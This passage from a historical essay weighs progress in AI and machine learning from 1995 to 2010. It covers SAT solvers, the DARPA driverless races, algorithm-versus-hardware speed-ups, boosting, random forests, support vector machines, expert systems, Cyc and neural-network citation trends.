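MoGo also ran on 800 processors of a borrowed European supercomputer. In tests that Grace reports, doubling a Go program's computing power let it beat the slower version about 65% of the time, and further doublings helped less and less. The supercomputer therefore probably made MoGo several stones stronger, but much of that gain depended on the new algorithm. Older Go programs relied mostly on handwritten knowledge, and an extra 800 processors would have done little for them.

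### Satisfiability and clause learning

Many reasoning problems can be expressed as satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs. They write a formula that can be satisfied exactly when the chip can make a particular error, so if no assignment satisfies it, the error is impossible. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, too many to try one by one.

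Take a dinner party with six possible guests, where each letter means that the person comes:

- If Bob comes, Cat comes: (not B or C)
- If Ann and Cat both come, Dan comes: (not A or not C or D)
- If Bob comes, Dan stays away: (not B or not D)
- Eve or Finn comes: (E or F)

Each line is a clause, and all four must be true. A solver might first guess that Ann comes, which forces nothing. It then guesses that Eve comes, which makes the last clause true, and then that Bob comes. Now the first clause forces Cat to come and the second forces Dan to come, but the third forces Dan to stay away, which is a contradiction.

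The standard solvers of the early 1990s would undo the latest guess, Bob, and continue. A clause-learning solver first traces the contradiction back through the clauses and finds that it came from the guesses about Ann and Bob, not the one about Eve. It adds a new clause, (not A or not B), and jumps back to the point just after its guess about Ann. The new clause immediately rules Bob out, and the solver can then complete a solution in which Cat stays at home and Eve comes.

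In this example the learned clause saves almost nothing. But if the solver had made 20 irrelevant guesses between Ann and Bob, the older method could have reached the same contradiction up to 2^20 (about a million) times, once for each combination of those guesses.

GRASP, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996, combined learning with this kind of jump. Chaff, from Princeton in 2001, made the method much faster. It tracked only two variables in each clause and checked the clause only when one of them took the wrong value. When guessing, it also gave priority to variables that had appeared in recent contradictions.

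Marques-Silva later ran solvers from different years on nine test problems with a limit of 30 minutes, and Grace reprints the times. A solver from 1994 finished two of them. GRASP, from two years later, finished four, Chaff finished six, and the best solvers of 2003 and 2008 each finished seven. One problem took the 1994 solver 311 seconds and GRASP 0.02 seconds, and two years of faster chips can't explain a gain that large. However, he chose the problems to illustrate progress, and it isn't clear which machines he used.

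Competitions are more reliable because the organisers fix the rules beforehand. Grace found that the best solving time for 189 practical and handmade problems that appeared in two successive contests fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009, on identical hardware. It fell by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011, when the processors were newer. Times fell most on the hardest problems. Satisfiability solvers therefore kept improving to the end of the decade, though no improvement in the competitions was as large as the one in the mid-1990s.

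### The DARPA races

In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van called Navlab 5 steered itself for 98% of a drive of about 2,850 miles across the United States, while a person worked the accelerator and brakes. In DARPA's races the following decade, each vehicle had to do all the driving itself, without remote help.

| Race | Course | Started | Finished | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, just over 7 miles |
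| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford's Stanley, 6 hours 54 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, just over 4 hours |

The first result made driverless vehicles look hopeless. Nineteen months later, 22 of the 23 starters got further than Sandstorm had in 2004, and Sandstorm itself finished second. The distances overstate the change a little, because the 2004 route had hairpin bends near the start and Sandstorm got stuck on one of them. But the later route was not simply easier, since it had narrower roads and more bends overall.

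Processors can't have become much more than twice as fast in nineteen months. Stanley ran on six processors designed for laptops. The teams mainly gained time to test, experience of what had gone wrong, and better software for dealing with unreliable sensors.

Stanley's main problem was that small errors in its estimated position and tilt made flat ground look like an obstacle. Sebastian Thrun's team recorded a person driving the car, treated the ground it crossed as safe, and used these examples to adjust a probabilistic model of the laser readings. The share of safe ground that the car mistook for an obstacle fell from about 12% to about 0.002%. Stanley also learned while it drove. Its lasers could assess the ground only about 25 metres ahead, so the software recorded the colour of ground the lasers had found safe and looked for the same colour further away in the camera picture.

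In the desert races, DARPA gave each team a detailed route with speed limits two hours before the start, and the vehicles did not have to deal with moving traffic. The 2007 race, on a closed air base in California, added junctions, parking and other cars, some with human drivers. Six vehicles finished, although two of them collided at low speed. Better sensors helped a lot this time, since five of the six finishers carried a new laser scanner with 64 beams that measured distances in every direction.

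The three races are strong evidence of rapid progress after 2004. They provide much less evidence about 1996 to 2003, when there was no comparable test.

### Old software on new computers

The cleanest way to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware is to run old and new programs on both old and new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, running three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and the same memory limit for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

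| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine solved 94 problems, while old software on the new machine solved 80. Both combinations reach 124 if we count every problem that at least one of their three solvers finished. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

The table also shows why no single percentage can divide the credit between software and hardware. New software alone adds 41 problems and new hardware alone adds 27, but together they add 138, so more than half of the gain needed both. Software accounts for 30% of the improvement if it is upgraded first and 80% if it is upgraded second. Averaging the two orders gives 55% for software and 45% for hardware.

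Nearly half of these twenty years lie outside the supposed winter, but another result from the same experiment helps to date the progress. On the 2019 computer, the best of the old solvers, from 2003, solved 93 of the 200 problems. MiniSat, from 2008, solved 178, and the winner of the 2019 contest solved 195. By this count, five-sixths of the improvement in software between 2003 and 2019 had happened by 2008. That share is probably too high, because the problems came from contests held in 2009 and 2012 and so suited the solvers of that time. With only 200 problems, the newest solvers also had little room to do better.

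Clause learning accounts for much of the software gain. Fichte and colleagues also tested the computer scientist Donald Knuth's simple versions of several generations of solver, all written in the same style. On the new machine, the version without clause learning solved 4 problems and the version with it solved 98. Using a program to simplify the formula beforehand raised the total without learning to 45, so simplification also helped.

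### Integer programming

People often cite integer programming, a field related to AI, as proof that better algorithms contribute more to progress than faster hardware. Solving an integer program means finding the whole numbers that make some total as large or as small as possible within given limits, such as how many lorries to send on each route. Experts in the field mostly worked in operations research rather than AI, though Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that AI journals were publishing a growing amount of work on similar problems by the early 2000s. Counting gains in integer programming as achievements of AI would be wrong, but they are useful for judging how much software can contribute.

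The best-known measurement comes from Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*. Robert Bixby, who worked on the commercial solver CPLEX, ran twelve versions of it from 1991 to 2007 on identical machines with 1,892 real problems. He multiplied each version's gain over the previous one and found a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times from software alone. The largest gain, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers implemented some thirty years of published theory.

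Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly and found a speed-up of only 68 times, as Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) report in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. He used the same programs as the other comparison and probably most of the same problems. The difference comes largely from the time limit of 30,000 seconds. If a problem would take the old version a year, about 30 million seconds, and takes the new one 30 seconds, the real gain is a million times, but a direct comparison stops the old version at 30,000 seconds and records a gain of only 1,000 times. The old version solved just 15% of the problems within the limit, so gains were often understated in this way. Comparing each version with the next largely avoids this, but it means multiplying gains measured on different sets of problems, which get harder as the solvers improve.

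Whether software or hardware improved more depends on how software progress is measured. Bixby estimates that computers became 1,600 times faster between 1988 and 2004. Over a period of the same length, software improved far less than that when measured directly, and far more when measured step by step. Other large figures probably repeat the step-by-step method, so they are unlikely to be independent confirmations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a doubling of speed every 13 months, or about 28,000 times over 16 years, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites 780,000 times for 1991 to 2015.

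Two shorter comparisons in Koch and colleagues' review fit 1995 to 2010 better. Software for solving integer programs became about 12 times faster between 1997 and 2002 (64% a year) and 4.7 times faster between 2002 and 2012 (17% a year). Progress was faster in the earlier period, when attendance at AI conferences was lowest.

Koch and colleagues found that from 2001 to 2020, better algorithms made solving about 50 times faster and better hardware made it about 20 times faster, on problems that both the old and new programs could solve. That comparison leaves out 149 of the 240 problems in the newest test collection, because the old programs could not solve them within a day even on the modern computer. The new programs typically solved each of these in less than two minutes. Faster hardware rarely makes such problems solvable, because solving time often grows so quickly with problem size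 that a machine 20 times faster barely helps.

Fields that get this much attention tend to be the ones that went well. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) took a broader sample, tracing more than a hundred families of algorithms. According to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), 30% to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items, so faster machines contributed more in most families. Grace looked at six fields and estimated that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement.

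That range is a reasonable guide for AI in these years, so anyone who uses a chess rating or a solving time as evidence against a winter in research should discount the improvement by half or more. A chess program that gained 50 points a year would still have gained about 25 of them from better software, so the software would still have been improving, though more slowly than the rating.

### Whether narrow victories count

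Deep Blue and the checkers proof each applied to only one game. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote just after the match that beating Kasparov "pales in comparison" with the real-world problems AI researchers were trying to solve. A field could produce such results for decades without getting any closer to general intelligence, and some researchers complained at the time that AI had given up on that goal.

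The objection that these successes were narrow is fair as a point about general intelligence, but it doesn't show that there was a winter. The same standard would also discount the 1980s boom, whose showpiece, XCON, only configured computers for one company.

The victories also differ in how far their methods carried over to other problems. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, and IBM retired the machine after the match. A SAT solver works on any problem that can be written as clauses, such as checking a chip design, drawing up a timetable or planning a robot's actions. Monte Carlo tree search needs little more than the rules of a game, and DeepMind combined it with deep neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The driverless races led to an industry. Thrun ran the self-driving car project that Google started in 2009, and he recruited engineers from the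 Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams.

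## New methods in machine learning and statistics

Researchers had far better tools for machine learning in 2003 than in 1995. Several remained in use after 2010, and ensembles of decision trees were still among the best choices for tabular data in 2026. This progress is hard to reconcile with a winter in research. But most of the people who developed these tools called their work machine learning or statistics rather than AI, and deep learning later replaced much of it for images, speech and text.

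### Bayesian networks and the turn to probability

Expert systems handled uncertainty badly. Some attached a level of confidence to their conclusions, but, as Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, they calculated it from arbitrarily assigned rules. Judea Pearl set out a sounder method in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Each item has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes, and the probability of a complete situation is the product of one entry from each table:

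P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | its causes) × … × P(xₙ | its causes)

A Bayesian network can greatly reduce the number of probabilities a program needs. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, and a program without a network might need a probability for each combination. If every fact depends directly on at most three others, the network needs no more than 30 × 8 = 240 probabilities.

Suppose that on any morning a car has a 2% chance of a flat battery and, independently, a 1% chance of an empty tank. Either fault stops it from starting, and nothing else does, so it fails to start on 2.98% of mornings. When it fails, the probability of a flat battery is 2 ÷ 2.98, or 67%. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, that fully explains the failure, so the probability of a flat battery drops back to 2%. In an expert system, the rule "if the car won't start, suspect the battery"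 would still apply unless someone had written an exception for an empty tank.

Pearl's book came out in 1988, so only the spread of his idea belongs to the supposed winter. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook is a good sign of that spread. Unlike the symbolic textbooks of the 1980s, it paid special attention to probability, and it presented AI as the design of agents that act on incomplete information to get the best expected result. Russell later said that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network sides had adopted the probabilistic approach "within just a few years". Lecturers around the world chose his book, which is stronger evidence than his own account because he had an obvious interest in making that claim.

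Researchers used probability in two different ways. Pearl wanted human experts to define the links in a network, so that the program could show a chain of meaningful reasons. Jelinek's speech group at IBM estimated its probabilities from text, including 100 million words of legal documents transcribed for the company's defence in an antitrust case. Most of the new methods after 1995 were closer to Jelinek's approach. Pearl has criticised modern systems that learn this way as "just fitting a curve to data".

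### Support vector machines

A support vector machine sorts cases into two classes, such as images of a 4 and images of a 9. Each case is a point in space, with one coordinate for each measurement. If a flat boundary can separate the two classes, usually many can, and the method picks the one with the widest gap, called the margin, on either side. Only the points at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine the boundary, so deleting the others would leave it unchanged.

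Vladimir Vapnik had worked out a method for perfectly separable classes by 1965. In real data, the classes usually overlap. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to allow some points on the wrong side of the boundary.

A theoretical result explains why the method can work with a huge number of measurements. If a boundary separates the training examples without mistakes, then, as Cortes and Vapnik recall,

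expected error on new cases ≤ expected number of support vectors ÷ number of training examples

With 1,000 examples and 40 support vectors on average, the expected error is at most 4%. The number of measurements doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more does no harm as long as the number of support vectors stays small. A researcher with 30 original measurements can add all their products of up to four factors, which gives more than 40,000 measurements. A flat boundary in this larger space can correspond to a complicated curve in the original one.

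A shortcut called a kernel makes this practical. The method only compares pairs of cases, and for products of up to four terms it can compare cases x and z by calculating (x·z + 1)⁴. That takes about 30 multiplications instead of 40,000. The problem of finding the best boundary also has a single optimum, whereas the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman got 32 different solutions when he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points.

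Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, reported results for 2,007 handwritten digits from postal codes. A support vector machine misread 4.1% of them, and a neural network designed for the task misread 5.1%. The gap is about 20 digits, too few to show that one method was generally better. Breiman nevertheless wrote that support vector machines were beginning to replace neural networks, and for about a decade he was largely right.

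### The lasso

In 1996 the statistician Robert Tibshirani published the lasso, a method for finding which of many measurements matter. Ordinary linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each measurement by a coefficient and adding up the results. It chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. The lasso adds a penalty for large coefficients and minimises

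sum of squared errors + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|)

where the b's are the coefficients and the researcher chooses the size of the penalty, λ.

The absolute values in the penalty make many coefficients exactly zero. If the measurements are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero. If that amount is 0.5, coefficients of 3.0, −1.2 and 0.4 become 2.5, −0.7 and 0, so the formula no longer uses the third measurement.

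Older methods of choosing which measurements to use were unstable. Breiman pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five measurements out of 30, and that many of the resulting formulas fit almost equally well but differ in which measurements appear to matter. The lasso is more stable because it changes its coefficients gradually, although its choice between two closely related measurements can still be arbitrary. It suited a kind of data that was becoming common in genetics, with thousands of genes and fewer than a hundred patients.

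### Boosting

Boosting combines many poor rules into one accurate rule. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) introduces it with a gambler who asks an expert how to pick winning horses. The expert can't state a complete strategy, but when shown the data for particular races, can always suggest a rule of thumb, such as betting on the horse that has won most often recently. The gambler has to decide which races to show the expert next and how to combine the rules.

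Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had asked whether any method that does slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that is as accurate as desired. Robert Schapire proved in 1989 that it can, and Yoav Freund found a more efficient way a year later. These early methods were awkward to use because the user had to know beforehand how much better than guessing the original method would do. Freund and Schapire (1997) removed this requirement in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* with an algorithm called AdaBoost, which they had first presented in 1995. They derived it from a method for dividing a gambler's money among friends who bet for him, which shifts the money towards those who have been winning.

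AdaBoost works as follows for a yes-or-no question:

1. Give every training example the same weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Train a simple rule and add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. This total is its error, ε.
3. Give the rule a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε), so that better rules count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each wrong example by e^α and of each correct one by e^−α, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
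5. Go back to step 2. At the end, the answer with the larger total vote wins.

If ten examples each have a weight of 0.1 and the first rule gets three of them wrong, its error is 30% and its vote is ½ ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.42. The algorithm then multiplies the weights of the three mistakes by 1.53 and the weights of the seven correct examples by 0.65. Each group's weights now add up to about 0.46, so after rescaling each group has exactly half the total weight. This happens in every round, whatever the error was. On the new weights the first rule is no better than tossing a coin, so the next rule has to capture something different.

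Suppose the next two rules also get three examples each wrong:

| Rule | Examples it gets wrong | Their total weight at that point | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 0.42 |
| Second | 4, 5, 6 | 21% | 0.65 |
| Third | 7, 8, 9 | 14% | 0.92 |

On example 1, the first rule is wrong, but its weight of 0.42 is less than the other two rules' combined weight of 1.57. The vote is closest on example 7, where the first two rules are right with a combined weight of 1.07 and the third is wrong with a weight of 0.92. The combined rule gets all ten examples right, although each of the three rules gets three wrong. A simple majority would also have worked here, because no two rules are wrong on the same example. Weighted votes matter more when some rules are much better than others.

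Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training examples the combined rule gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of

2 × √(ε × (1 − ε))

If every rule has a weighted error of 30%, each round multiplies the upper bound on the training error by 0.917. After 80 rounds the bound is below one in a thousand, so the combined rule makes no mistakes on a set of 1,000 training examples. This requires finding a rule with a weighted error of at most 30% in every round, which gets harder as the weight shifts to difficult examples.

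When boosting was run for many rounds, the error on new cases often kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. The first theory of boosting had predicted that too many rounds would make the program memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones, which happened less often. Boosting combines the votes of many simple classifiers, and Schapire and others attributed its success to the size of the winning majority. Further rounds widen narrow majorities on the training examples, much as training a support vector machine widens the margin between classes. This explanation was incomplete, because algorithms that explicitly maximised the smallest margin did worse than AdaBoost. Breiman wrote in 2001 that no theory for realistic amounts of data explained why boosting worked so well.

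Boosting is also sensitive to wrongly labelled data. If someone has labelled a picture of a 4 as a 9, good rules will keep classifying it as a 4. The algorithm counts each of these answers as a mistake and gives the picture more weight, so the labelling error has more and more influence on later rules.

### Random forests

A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple questions. In the 1970s Breiman used one to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from measurements of their molecular fragments. The tree's questions came from a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and its answers were right 95% of the time. Trees are easy to read but unstable. Breiman found that removing 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a very different tree with almost the same error rate.

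His random forests use this instability. The program grows about a hundred trees, each from a different random sample of the training cases. At each branch it considers only a few randomly chosen measurements. It then takes the most common answer among the trees. Breiman explained in *Random Forests* that the error of the forest depends on how good the individual trees are and how strongly their answers are correlated. The random choices make the trees slightly worse but much less alike. Tin Kam Ho, Yali Amit and Donald Geman had published similar ideas a few years earlier.

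| Task | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

Breiman reported these results himself, and a single tree is easy to outperform. He also compared the forest with 18 other methods on four public data sets, and it ranked first on all four. That comparison used a 1994 study, so it left out the strongest competing methods, AdaBoost and the general form of the support vector machine, which came later. Breiman claimed only that his method's error rates "compare favorably" with AdaBoost's and that it copes better with noise.

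### Conditional random fields and topic models

Two methods from the early 2000s dealt with text. In 2001 John Lafferty, Andrew McCallum and Fernando Pereira introduced conditional random fields, which label every word in a sentence, for example as part of a person's name or a place name. The hidden Markov models of the time described how labels and words arise together, which made it awkward to use several overlapping clues about the same word. A conditional random field scores each possible series of labels directly:

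probability of the labels, given the sentence ∝ e^(sum of the weights of all clues that apply)

In "Jordan signed the contract", the capital letter suggests a name, and the verb "signed" suggests a person more than a country. Training a conditional random field gives each clue a weight, and the clues don't have to be independent. The original test was to label words by part of speech. A hidden Markov model got 5.7% of words wrong, and a conditional random field with the same information got 5.6% wrong. Adding clues about spelling reduced the conditional random field's error to 4.3%, so most of the benefit came from being able to use more information.

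David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published the best-known topic model in 2003. It treats a topic as a list of words with probabilities, and a document as a mixture of topics. If an article is 70% about genetics and 30% about computing, and "sequence" makes up 2% of words in the first topic and 1% in the second, its predicted share of the article's words is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 1% = 1.7%. Training estimates the topics and mixtures from the word counts. The documents don't need labels, so a historian could sort a million newspaper articles by subject without reading them first. Because the model ignores word order, it can identify an article's subject but not the claims made about it.

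### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman thought most statisticians were missing these developments. He described two cultures. In the first, a statistician assumes the data came from a particular kind of formula with random noise, estimates the numbers in the formula and draws conclusions from them. In the second, the analyst treats the process that produced the data as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. He put 98% of statisticians in the first group and said the second consisted mainly of young computer scientists, physicists and engineers, "plus a few aging statisticians".

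His career explains some of his impatience. He had left a university post and spent thirteen years as a consultant, working on problems such as predicting smog in Los Angeles a day ahead. That project had seven years of readings on more than 450 variables, but it failed because the methods of the 1970s raised too many false alarms. When he described decision trees to a prominent statistician, the statistician's first question was "What's the model for the data?"

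Breiman's main example was a study of 155 hepatitis patients. Assuming that every patient would survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard method in medicine, reduced that to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. Breiman also measured how important each variable was by shuffling its values among the patients and checking how much worse the forest's predictions became. Variables 12 and 17 ranked highest, and predicting from either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%. In the logistic regression, the most important variables were 7 and 11, but predicting from those two together was less accurate than assuming that everyone survives. Breiman concluded that a method that predicts poorly is also a poor guide to causes. His argument is persuasive, but the forest made only about eight fewer errors than logistic regression among the 155 patients.

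The journal printed replies from several statisticians. David Cox, who had devised one of the standard models for survival data, agreed that the new work belonged in statistics but objected to making prediction the main goal. He argued that scientists often have to predict what will happen under new conditions, such as how an epidemic will develop or how fewer medical X-rays would affect cancer rates, and that they can't do this from past data without some understanding of the process. Breiman accepted this, and replied that astronomy and genetics were now producing data on a scale where nobody could begin with a formal model.

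Bradley Efron of Stanford said that "new methods always look better than old ones", and his rule applies to every result in this section. People who test a new method choose examples that suit it and put less effort into tuning the old one. Efron also thought Breiman had exaggerated the divide, and said that far more than 2% of the statisticians around Stanford cared about prediction. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, said its engineers had used something close to decision trees since the 1960s.

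Statisticians and computer scientists did draw closer. By 2001 Efron's colleagues Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Tibshirani had shown that boosting was closely related to a familiar kind of statistical model. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, recalls that computer scientists in the 1990s largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded anyway.

### Whether these methods count as AI

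The fairest way to classify commercial products was by what their makers and funders called them at the start, and the same rule works for methods. Under that rule, only Bayesian networks are clearly AI. The lasso was statistics, and the other five methods came from machine learning, whose researchers had their own conferences and journals. Breiman went to his first NIPS conference in 1992 expecting neural networks to disappoint him, because he thought they had been overhyped, as AI had been. He changed his mind when he saw how well they predicted.

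This supports the view that the name "AI" was out of favor. A strict definition of AI that excludes machine learning also leaves the period with few new AI methods, since Pearl's book dates from 1988. But modern chatbots and image generators also come from machine learning, so a historian who counts them as AI has to count boosting and support vector machines too. AI societies were also interested in these methods at the time. For example, Freund and Schapire's introduction to boosting first appeared in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

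Many of the ideas behind these methods also predated 1995, including the widest-margin boundary, the decision tree and the first proof that boosting is possible. In these cases the main achievement was turning a theoretical result or an unreliable tool into a method that worked on ordinary data, which was still substantial progress. AdaBoost, for example, could use almost any simple rule and needed only one setting, the number of rounds.

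### A test of lasting value

A method's later use is a better guide to its value than the excitement around its publication. Citations, products and current practice each reflect part of that use.

For *Science's Golden Oldies* (2025), Richard Van Noorden asked three bibliometricians which works scientists cited most in papers published in 2023. Four of the top ten were about machine learning, and two of those, Breiman's random forests paper and a 1997 paper on neural networks, appeared between 1995 and 2010. Breiman's paper came eighth across all of science, with between 6,266 and 12,294 citations depending on the database. A citation shows that scientists used a method, even if some cite the original paper out of habit without reading it.

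Some of the methods were also used in consumer products. Viola and Jones's 2001 face detector, later built into digital cameras, used boosting to choose a small set of useful light-and-dark patterns from a very large number. Microsoft's Kinect game controller, released in late 2010, used a forest of decision trees to identify which part of a player's body each point in the image belonged to.

The best evidence for tree ensembles is that people still use them. In 1999 Friedman developed gradient boosting, which trains each new tree to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. Fast versions such as XGBoost and LightGBM became standard in the 2010s for data in rows and columns, such as loan applications or hospital records. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared tree ensembles, neural networks and newer "foundation models" on 3,030 such data sets and found no dominant winner.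 Tree ensembles can therefore still compete with newer methods after 25 years in which computers became much faster.

Boosted trees are losing their lead to tabular foundation models, though. These are large neural networks trained once on many tables. They can then make predictions for a new table, usually in under a second, according to *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). That paper compared six of them on 153 data sets, and the most successful was best on only about a third. New ones keep appearing, including the *Seldon TFM family* (2026) in November. Even so, boosted trees may remain useful for running the newer models with less computing power. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to transfer what a foundation model has learned into trees that run on an ordinary processor.

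A guest article in the newsletter Turing Post reports that 77% of machine-learning applications in more than 5,000 papers from Nature journals used traditional methods such as random forests and XGBoost. This figure is often repeated but deserves less trust, because the article promotes the publisher's own report and the result depends on which methods count as traditional. XGBoost, for example, dates from the 2010s.

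The test is also flawed, because the methods in this section are famous for having lasted and so were likely to pass. A fair test would start with everything that excited researchers in 1996. Haigh mentions an AI textbook chapter from that year that listed artificial life, broadly the imitation of living things in software and robots, as one of three main approaches to the field. Artificial life soon faded as a unified discipline. A fair test would also have to include genetic algorithms, which Haigh describes as a hot area of those years. The test can therefore show that the period produced several lasting methods, but not that it produced more than other periods of the same length.

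### Whether deep learning bypassed this work

Deep learning replaced many of these methods in the areas that made AI famous after 2010. In 2012, neural networks beat systems that used support vector machines at classifying photographs. In language processing, large neural models later replaced conditional random fields for most tasks, and they now compete with topic models for sorting documents. A history of modern chatbots could reasonably leave out most of the methods in this section.

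As of 2026, deep neural networks had not replaced the methods of 1995 to 2010 for data in tables. Even for images and text, the change was gradual. The object detector that Girshick and his colleagues built in 2014 used a deep network to describe each part of a photograph and support vector machines to decide what was there. For several years, many of the best programs for finding names in text used a conditional random field as the last layer of a neural network.

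The later replacement of support vector machines is also weak evidence of a winter, because most technical methods are eventually replaced and these were useful for more than fifteen years first. A better argument for the bypass view is that they drew talented people away from neural networks, so the field spent a decade improving the wrong method. But nobody could have known this from the results of the time, because the two approaches were about equally good at reading digits. AlexNet's victory also depended on a huge collection of labelled photographs and on cheap graphics chips that researchers could program for other purposes, neither of which they had in 2001.

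## Areas that shrank or stalled: expert systems, neural networks and general intelligence

The best case for calling these years a winter comes from particular subfields. Research on expert systems shrank sharply and never recovered. Neural networks fell out of favour at the leading machine-learning and vision conferences from the late 1990s until about 2010, although people in other fields kept using them. Few researchers worked directly on human-level intelligence, but insiders were already complaining about that before 1995.

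### Expert systems after 1995

The titles of conference papers give a rough idea of how quickly researchers moved away from expert systems. In 1989 AAAI set up a second conference, for AI programs already in use. Senator counted the titles there that contained the word "expert" and found 21 among the 73 papers of 1989 to 1991 (29%) and 5 among the 35 papers of 1995 and 1996 (14%). Titles with the word "knowledge" also fell, from 18% to 11%, so a switch to the name "knowledge-based systems" doesn't explain the drop. At AAAI's main research conference, expert systems had disappeared from titles. The numbers are small, and the series ends in 1996 because the second conference then began to accept programs not yet in use.

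Customers left more slowly, and the North American market was still worth about $250 million in 1997. According to the National Research Council, companies were also building small expert systems into other software. Senator adds that Oracle and other database systems gained rule processing, and Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that rules were also central to network security.

XCON, the showpiece expert system of the 1980s, turned customers' orders into working configurations, and it influenced later commercial software. One of Trilogy's founders learned about XCON as a student at Stanford, and the company combined rules with newer methods in its marketing software. Another founder used the same approach to sell personal computers over the internet, turning XCON's original task into a web service.

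Senator argues that the stand-alone product failed because it solved too little of the customer's problem. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnoses well saves little time. Different agents may handle one airline reservation over several days, so the airline mainly needs a good database, and any rules have to work inside it. The specialist firms declined slowly. Inference was acquired in 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp lasted until it sold its assets in 2019.

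"Winter" fairly describes what happened to expert-systems research, except that the word suggests a later recovery. The useful part of the technology became an ordinary programming technique, and most researchers had no reason to return to the rest.

### Cyc

Cyc, the most ambitious symbolic project of the 1980s, continued through the whole period. Douglas Lenat started it to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked. His staff wrote down everyday facts by hand, such as that trees are usually outdoors and that people stop buying things once they die. In *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research*, Baard (2003) reported for Wired News that, with enough of these facts, Cyc could answer a request for "pictures of strong, adventurous people" with a photograph of a man climbing a cliff. Lenat estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take 2,000 person-years, after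 which he expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading.

Cyc moved to a private company in 1994, as the industrial consortium that paid for it was breaking up. It had more than a million rules by 2003 and has since grown to 30 million, but it never learned to read in the way Lenat had hoped. Haigh thinks one reason may be that nobody could build a single consistent collection of facts on that scale. He also writes that the consortium gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures probably describe the consortium as a whole, because 400 people would have put in 2,000 person-years in five years, and Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc had taken about 100 person-years.

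Cyc's survival shows that a large symbolic project could still get funding after the boom, but Cyc was almost the only one that did. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the field, said in 2003 that Lenat was the only researcher who had committed himself to building a broad common-sense system.

### Neural networks in the citation counts

Neural networks are harder to assess because the publication counts conflict with participants' memories. In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) collected two sets of papers from Web of Science. One has 106,278 papers that use terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron" or "deep learning", and the other has 65,522 papers that use symbolic terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" or "Lisp". They counted the publications that each set cited and charted the ratio between the two counts from 1935 to 2005. Symbolic AI had the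 higher count from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, but neural networks led again from the mid-1990s, so the chart shows no sign of a second period of neglect.

The chart is poor evidence about activity at the time, though. It shows neural networks ahead in the 1940s, before most of the search terms existed, so it almost certainly plots each cited work by its publication year. A paper from 1997 that nobody read until 2013 would then raise the line for 1997. Many of the citing papers must come from the deep-learning boom, since Cardon and colleagues ran their searches in February 2018.

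The ratio of neural-network to symbolic citations can also rise because symbolic citations fall. If citations to neural-network papers stayed at 1,000 while citations to symbolic papers fell from 2,000 to 500, the ratio would go from 0.5 to 2. Because expert systems declined, a fall in symbolic citations probably explains some of the change in the mid-1990s.

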